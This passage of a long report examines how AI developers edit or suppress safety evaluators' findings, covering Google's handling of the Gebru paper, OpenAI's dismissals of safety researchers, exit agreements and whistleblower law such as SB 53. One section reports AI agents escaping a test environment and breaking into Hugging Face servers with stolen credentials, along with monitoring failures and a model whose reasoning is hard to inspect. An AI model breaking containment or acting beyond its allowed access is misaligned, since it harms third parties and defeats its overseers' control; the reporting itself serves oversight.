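An evaluator's first draft is therefore worth keeping. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the federal litigation ruled that lawyers' messages urging changes to a slide deck were privileged, but ordered Meta to hand over the original deck, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports. Such disclosure helps people who are already suing, often years after the event, but not a customer who reads a system card on launch day. It also can't help if the study was never run.

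Lawyers also have good reasons to edit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out that a court may mistake one employee's speculation for the company's conclusion, and that a researcher who writes "this is negligence" is offering a legal opinion she is not qualified to give. If the hypothetical evaluator wrote that releasing the model would be criminally reckless, a lawyer could fairly ask her to report the volunteers' success rates instead. That edit would make her report more precise, unlike deleting the rates, which would make it less precise.

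### Softer words at Google

In 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on research papers. Employees said it began in June. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

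One of these papers discussed systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but said they need not hide real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that such systems can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results". The published version said they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed all references to Google products. Both statements can be true of the same technology, so whoever chooses between them influences what most readers remember about it.

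Another paper, closer to a safety evaluation, showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. Google published it after the authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. In February 2021, co-author Nicholas Carlini told hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits. His email, which Reuters saw, listed changes from "concerns" to "considerations" and from "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

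Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately. That could explain the removal of "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it hardly explains the change from "concerns" to "considerations".

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, admitted to staff that month that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules and a questionnaire to sort papers by risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Clearer rules would help researchers know what to expect, but the reported changes gave them no way to appeal to anyone outside management.

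### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Google went beyond editing in the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. She and five co-authors had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of the risks of large language models, a type of model Google's search engine already used. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the survey covered the models' energy use, the prejudice they absorb from training data, the research they crowd out and how their fluent text can mislead people.

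According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru in late November 2020 to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues, and gave her about a week. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of criticisms of the paper, but allowed him only to read it aloud to her. By Gebru's account, the unnamed critics said the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

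Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper. When Kacholia repeated the order, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a transition. Google refused and ended her employment immediately, also objecting to an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says she was fired.

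Dean gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had submitted it for review one day before the conference deadline instead of the two weeks Google required. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review.

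By both sides' accounts, Google first approved the paper, executives then ordered the authors to withdraw it, and Google would not identify everyone it had consulted. The two sides still dispute whether the executives objected to the paper's scholarship or to its conclusions. The late submission gives Google's version some support, but a missed deadline would justify a delay more easily than an order to retract, and authors can add missing references.

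"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published despite Google's objections. It drew on published research, and one co-author, Emily Bender, had a copy and a tenured job at the University of Washington. An in-house evaluator who has tested an unreleased model usually lacks these advantages. The employer owns the data, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test until the model is released.

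### Late reports and publishing limits at OpenAI

A company that intends to publish a safety report can still weaken it by publishing late. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks before publishing its safety report. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was also available without a safety report at the time.

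A less capable model may well need less scrutiny. But if the company decides which models count as frontier, it also decides which evaluators' findings reach the public. Customers who receive a report weeks after launch have already decided whether to use the product.

Several former employees have complained that OpenAI restricted what they could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

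Miles Brundage gave similar reasons when he left that October. He wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He left on good terms. Sam Altman had commented on drafts of his farewell post, and OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models, though Brundage worried that accepting might compromise his independence. Meyer adds that Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. An evaluator may doubt that the board would protect her papers if even a director can be criticised for one.

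The next public complaints came from OpenAI's economic researchers. In December 2025 WIRED reported that four unnamed people believed the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham had left the economic research team in September after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research. He wrote to colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reproduces part of WIRED's report. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company had to act as a responsible leader. OpenAI says it has only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit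 Argue* (2025).

These complaints came from people who did different work and left at different times, so a single quarrel is unlikely to explain them all. But the evidence is weaker than in Google's case, where Reuters could compare drafts with published papers. The accusations against OpenAI rest mainly on what former and anonymous employees say about its motives.

### Telling protection from suppression

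Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what their evaluators write. A detailed account of an uplift trial could help someone repeat the hazardous procedure. A report on a flaw in the filters could help people exploit it before the company fixes it, and a description of how a model was built could give rivals the company's trade secrets. None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of volunteers in a trial, because knowing it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

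Other cases are harder to judge. If the evaluator reports that this model nearly doubles people's chance of success, she also tells malicious readers which model to use. The company could reasonably delay publishing that sentence until it has better filters, but a company that only wanted to protect its launch would give the same reason. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart from the published text, so their judgment of the delay depends largely on how the company made the decision.

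Four safeguards would help. The company would give the evaluator its reason in writing, name the person who made the decision, tell readers that it had removed something, and let her appeal to someone outside management who can read the full report. Google's handling of Gebru's paper fell short on all four:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Google and Gebru's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Changing the explanation later | Her manager read the objections aloud |
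| Named decision-maker | Avoiding responsibility | Google withheld the reviewers' names; Dean later said he and Kacholia had decided |
| Notice of removal | Letting readers assume the report is complete | Removing the names would have hidden Google employees' part in the work |
| Appeal outside management | Letting managers judge their own decision | Kacholia gave the order and also rejected Gebru's offer |

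A company can still give "security" as the reason for every deletion. A written reason is useful mainly because someone else can check it against the deleted text, so the appeal matters most. Legal privilege need not prevent that check inside the company, because the privilege belongs to the company rather than to the lawyer or the manager. Directors who hear an appeal can therefore normally read the legal advice too.

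Notifying readers places little burden on the company. A system card could state that the company removed two laboratory details to prevent misuse, and that the trial had 40 volunteers although the evaluator asked for 200. The same rule could apply to an outside evaluator's report that a developer has the right to redact. The appeal would also have to finish before the release, or customers would already be relying on the edited summary when they use the model.

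## Dismissals and resignations of safety staff at AI developers

An evaluator who loses an argument over her tests or her report can accept the decision, resign, or keep objecting and risk dismissal. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate a serious failure of the company's controls. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers suspect the company punished them for working closely with outsiders.

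### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also assessed the incident. METR and OpenAI published their accounts on 26 August, according to the Office of Representative Casar.

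Outside investigators depend on the developer for their evidence. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused any of their requests. METR's contact inside OpenAI had an important job because an employee who knows what data exist can tell investigators what to ask for.

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, and 20 House Democrats cited it in a letter to Sam Altman (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident and said they flagged the breach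 more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might have given the company time to step in, although OpenAI ran that test with the benefit of hindsight.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three had campaigned to keep models monitorable, meaning people can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and notice if it plans something harmful.

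On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Some of the chats used disappearing messages.

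OpenAI had reason to be nervous about leaks, because a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. After the dismissals, the company said the researchers had gone "outside established company procedures" and it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

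The three researchers describe different cases. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang says the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both accounts. Balesni says he lost his job for speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

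On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny that they were The Information's source and say the article damaged their effort to get developers to agree on limits for designs that are hard to monitor. Wang says the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni says he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

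Korbak argues that OpenAI had no settled rules for him to break. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both sides could settle part of this dispute by publishing the policy that applied in August, with its date.

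### What the two sides have not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly explained what information each researcher shared, with whom, or which rule this broke. It announced the three dismissals together, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accuses Wang of the same offence as Korbak. It told Fortune about several violations without linking them to METR or Hugging Face. Yet *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's first explanation covered work involving an outside evaluator. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI objects to how Korbak shared information rather than to his talking to METR, but no one can check this unless the company gives details.

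The researchers' account also has gaps. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, but their letter, published before the reports about their phones, does not mention Signal or Greenblatt. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of guilt, because people who worry about security often use them to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone, but they also erase the record that could clear the sender. The researchers mention a rumour that one of them shared a memo written for the board, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

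In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted a reply by 13 November and a promise from Altman not to fire staff who share safety information. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in mid-November the company announced that METR and three other groups would carry out assessments from inside it.

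Retaliation could plausibly explain the dismissals, but so could a leak inquiry that found real breaches. OpenAI gave Korbak the reason for his dismissal orally, which counts somewhat against the company because he cannot hold it to an explanation it never wrote down. Timnit Gebru had the same difficulty at Google, where her manager could only read her the objections to her paper aloud.

### Informing outsiders under the employer's rules

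Even if OpenAI is right about these three people, their case shows a problem for anyone with Korbak's job, who has to give an outside evaluator information that the company would normally protect. The employee has to share enough for the investigation without breaking the confidentiality rules. The employer decides, often afterwards, whether she shared too little or too much, and it has an interest in what the evaluator finds.

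Suppose an outside investigator asks the invented evaluator 100 questions about her 40-volunteer trial, and each answer carries, on average, a 1% chance that the company will later call it a breach. If she answers them all, the chance that the company calls at least one answer a breach is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). If she answers only the 20 safest questions, at a risk of 0.2% each, the chance falls to about 4%. That choice would be reasonable, but the investigator would get only a fifth of the answers, even without the company forbidding any.

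The company can reduce this risk without giving up its secrets. Before the investigation starts, it can list in writing what she may share and name a person to rule on doubtful cases within a day. If that person approves an answer, nobody can dismiss her for it later. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for something similar, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. She could also use a channel that records every message, which would protect her against false accusations, though she might speak less frankly if her managers could read them.

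Someone who doesn't work for management still needs to interpret such rules. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after losing their jobs, when those bodies could at most ask for a reversal. If a board committee had to approve the dismissal of safety staff, it would hear both sides while the employee still had her job and access to her documents. Whistleblower law, where it applies, usually helps only after the dismissal.

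### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague over alleged leaks (The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says the human resources department then gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board, and that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was the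 reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028 as confidential. The company told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

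Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing a document, and in both cases OpenAI decided for itself what was sensitive. But Aschenbrenner makes a more specific allegation of retaliation than the 2026 researchers do, because he says OpenAI named the memo as a reason. If he is right, the company punished him for telling directors about a risk they were supposed to oversee. That would make a reporting line to the board much less useful, since an employee who can expect a formal warning for using it will probably keep quiet. However, this is only his account, and he had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to the one about a leak.

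In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the US radio station KFGO. Criticising a company should not protect an employee from discipline for misconduct. But when the company investigates its own critic, outsiders have only the accounts of two interested parties. An investigator who reports to the board, and who records the evidence and the penalties other employees received for similar conduct, would give them a better account.

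### People who resigned

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that he had called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know how test results became published text, so a specific complaint from him about an altered finding would be strong evidence, but a broken culture is a broader and vaguer charge. OpenAI had just withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives its reply some support, though a company can delay a model and still edit its reports too favourably.

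Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused the leading developers of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that he thought AI could cause human extinction and believed neither company was acting responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon therefore seem to disagree more about whether someone who believes in the danger should work at Anthropic than about the danger itself. Coxon objected to the race itself, so his resignation is little evidence of how Anthropic treats an evaluator who reports an awkward result.

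Other people leave over a particular product. In February 2026 a researcher quit OpenAI after two years because of "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users. She could explain her reasons openly because the plan was already public. An evaluator who objects to an unreleased model would have to reveal confidential information to explain her reasons as clearly.

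### Whether safety staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an essay on 8 October 2026 called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If in-house evaluators followed his advice, developers would lose most of them, so it bears on whether a developer should rely on them at all.

One reason for a good evaluator to resign is that her work makes her employer look more careful than it is. Her test results appear in the system card and reassure customers, whether or not she can influence the release. Executives disregarded the two employees who warned about monitoring at OpenAI, yet the company could still truthfully tell outsiders that it employed people to worry about such things. An evaluator who stays also gains more shares and friends at the company each year, which may make her a steadily worse judge of her own influence. She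 would have less access at an outside evaluator, but she could bring it experience that is hard to find elsewhere.

The best argument for staying is that someone has to do safety work inside the company. OpenAI's researchers found the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and if they had all resigned in the summer, the company might have released it. Korbak and his colleagues make this argument even after losing their jobs. They write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and urge their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that people who stay can organise.

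A second reply is that the company can replace an evaluator who leaves, and may lose little by doing so if many able people want the job. But the people who apply after a public dispute over safety will tend to be those who worry less about safety. In-house evaluations could then become more favourable to the company even if no manager interferes.

These replies depend heavily on whether management listens, and the evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Executives dismissed a warning before the Hugging Face breach and acted on one after it. An evaluator at a company that listens only after accidents can still do some good, though less than she may believe. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job 20 days later, and his colleagues will have noticed the timing even if the two events were unrelated.

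Bengio's advice would also have a different effect if many people followed it at once. A developer can replace one evaluator within months. If 50 left shortly before a launch, it would have to delay the model or release it without proper tests, and the public would know. OpenAI's staff used this kind of power in 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to leave and got Altman reinstated. But safety staff can resign only once, and afterwards the people still running the company would be those who didn't object.

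An evaluator who stays can at least guard against getting used to compromises. She might decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a second trial cut from 200 volunteers to 40 or a summary that hides her main result. If she also tells a friend outside the company about this decision, she will find it harder to explain the event away if it happens.

### What outsiders can infer from departures and silence

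People resign for many reasons, including exhaustion, a better offer, or having enough money to stop working. Some object to the company's strategy even though nobody has interfered with their findings. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). That is far more than ordinary turnover and is good evidence of discontent. But the departures were not independent of one another, because people follow colleagues they admire, and Jan Leike publicly complained that products had taken priority over safety, not that managers had changed his results.

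Silence from employees is no more informative. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. One would expect this whether the agreements worked or the employees had little to report.

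A calculation with invented numbers shows how little either kind of evidence should change an outsider's mind. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company suppressed an evaluator's finding. For each thing the evaluator might do next, the table gives its probability if the company suppressed the finding, its probability if the company did not, and the outsider's revised estimate after seeing it.

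| What the evaluator does | If the company suppressed her finding | If it did not | Revised chance of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses the company in public | 5% | 1% | 68% |
| Resigns without an accusation | 25% | 15% | 42% |
| Stays and says nothing | 70% | 84% | 26% |

Her resignation raises the estimate from 30% to 42%, and her silence lowers it only to 26%, because most people keep quiet in either case. A public accusation raises the estimate much more, but an outsider who believed it would still be wrong about a third of the time. Attaching a first draft to the accusation would raise the estimate further.

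Developers could make the silence of former safety staff more informative by making it easier for them to speak. They could release departing staff from any promise that stops them describing how the company handled their findings, while still protecting model designs and hazardous details. Independent directors could also interview everyone who leaves a safety team, with no manager present, and publish how many reported pressure to change a result. If nobody reported pressure under those conditions, the company's critics would have better reason to believe the company.

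## Reporting channels and legal protection from retaliation

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they described how it had handled a safety concern. California and the European Union have since given people who raise safety concerns some legal protection from retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm for raising a concern. How well the law protects an in-house evaluator depends on what she reports and whom she tells.

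### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The agreement lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation, according to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake.

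Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the terms. Gizmodo reports that documents leaked to Vox then suggested otherwise, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' shares at risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI told former staff on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, OpenAI also released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

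The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a former employee could find out whether it was a bluff only by risking her shares. The reversal also did less for current employees. Under the new terms, the hypothetical evaluator could leave, criticise the company and keep her $500,000 of vested shares, but she would still forfeit the other $1.5 million if OpenAI dismissed her.

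That July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's older agreements. They alleged that the company had made employees waive their right to the payments federal law offers whistleblowers, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators.

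### The Right to Warn letter

The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the June 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it mainly protects reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI developers to commit to four principles:

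- Developers would not ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away benefits they had already earned.
- Staff and former staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation through a verifiably anonymous process.
- Developers would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Developers would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

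The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee and her employer will often disagree about whether the other processes have failed. Hilton and colleagues conceded that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The signatures suggest how much the group feared retaliation. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and only one of the seven named signatories, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, then worked at either company.

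### Whom California protects

California addressed part of the letter with *SB 53*, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to show that anyone broke a law.

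A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. An in-house evaluator who tests for catastrophic dangers almost certainly qualifies. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts could read the definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to look for weaknesses by attacking models. Early drafts of the bill covered them, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

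"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning too. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that helped a criminal carry out a huge cyberattack would fall outside the definition if the criminal directed the model throughout.

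The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful activity can still be deadly, as the US government's atomic tests in Nevada were.

California's older whistleblower law protects all employees, "covered" or not, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 made this protection more useful by adding to the violations they can report. For example, a large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework or if it makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

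If a covered employee sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose an evaluator reports a danger, and a month later the company dismisses her, saying she leaked a document. She wins if the judge thinks that the report contributed to her dismissal and that the company would probably, but not clearly, have dismissed her for the leak alone. This rule matters most when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal, as they do about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

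The judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal will frighten her colleagues into silence.

### Telling a manager or using the hotline

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and then try an official channel before they approach the press. A manager who hears a concern knows who raised it, but SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells someone with authority over her, if her concern meets the law's tests.

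Reporting internally can look more dangerous than it is. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI developers, suggests that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved internal whistleblowers. But if 95% of people who report concerns do so internally, 90% of cases is slightly less than their share. Comparing the two risks would require knowing how many people reported each way and suffered no harm.

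An employee who doesn't trust her manager can use a hotline. OpenAI's compliance team runs an anonymous one, the Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company shares a named reporter's identity only with people who need to know it, and says it cannot use metadata to identify anyone who reports anonymously.

The content of a report can still identify its author. If only five people know that the company cut a trial from 200 volunteers to 40, a manager has a one in five chance of identifying the evaluator by guessing at random, and a better chance if he remembers who complained. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a developer from trying to identify an internal whistleblower.

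OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from allegations of misconduct. If someone credibly alleges a violation of law or policy, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. For a safety concern, compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation.

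That approach makes some sense, because safety researchers often disagree in good faith and an investigator cannot settle a scientific question by interviewing witnesses. But it doesn't help an evaluator much if the person who made the decision is the problem. The compliance team could find that the executive who approved 40 volunteers had the authority to do so and knew the evaluator wanted 200, and close the case without asking whether 40 were enough.

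Anthropic's first published reporting policy covered suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI reports that the reporting policy did not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic said it handled under unpublished policies. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer through an outside company's anonymous system. That officer has shared the release decision with the chief executive, so an evaluator who thought a release had breached the scaling policy could be reporting it to one of the people who approved it.

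The companies were slow to publish their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI launched a campaign for publication in mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted developers that had published its policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*. One developer, which AIWI did not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. In November 2025, xAI and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that they had unpublished policies (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). Anthropic published its policy soon afterwards, and OpenAI revised its own in January 2026. Alphabet and Meta did not reply when Transformer asked about their plans.

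An employee also has to know that a channel exists and trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and found that many did not know about, understand or trust their company's system. One told the group that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI campaigns on this subject and gave no percentage, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The group has since worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of AI company staff, which could produce better evidence.

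Soltes (2020), in *Paper versus Practice*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies in other industries by submitting enquiries about possible misconduct. At about a fifth of them, he met obstacles to reporting, such as contact details that did not work. A director at an AI developer could run the same test on the company's own hotline in an afternoon.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports at US public companies, using data from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting system. Companies where use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Reports may have let managers fix problems before anyone sued. But staff may also report more at companies that already treat people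 well, which would face fewer lawsuits anyway. In either case, a developer should not treat a lack of hotline reports as a good sign.

### Reaching the board or a regulator

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must update the reporter monthly and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It must leave out any officer or director accused in the report.

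Quarterly sharing is too slow for many releases. If the directors receive reports every 13 weeks and the evaluator files hers six weeks before the launch, at a random point in that cycle, they have about a 46% chance (6/13) of seeing it in time. She could write to a director directly, but the director would then normally know her name. SB 53 would probably protect her, because directors have authority over employees, though no court seems to have tested this. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for writing to directors, but that was before the law existed.

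A covered employee can report outside the company to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. The law exempts her report from public records requests, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it does not guarantee her anonymity or confidentiality. It is also unclear what the Attorney General could do about a danger that does not involve a violation of the law. The law does not define "federal authority," and a member of Congress may not count as one.

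The penalty for retaliation is also small. California can fine a developer up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns $10,000 in about ten minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because a dismissed evaluator can seek damages and the court can make the developer pay her legal fees.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, with identifying details removed. The summary should show how often employees use the channel, but not how many considered reporting and decided against it.

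### Going to the press

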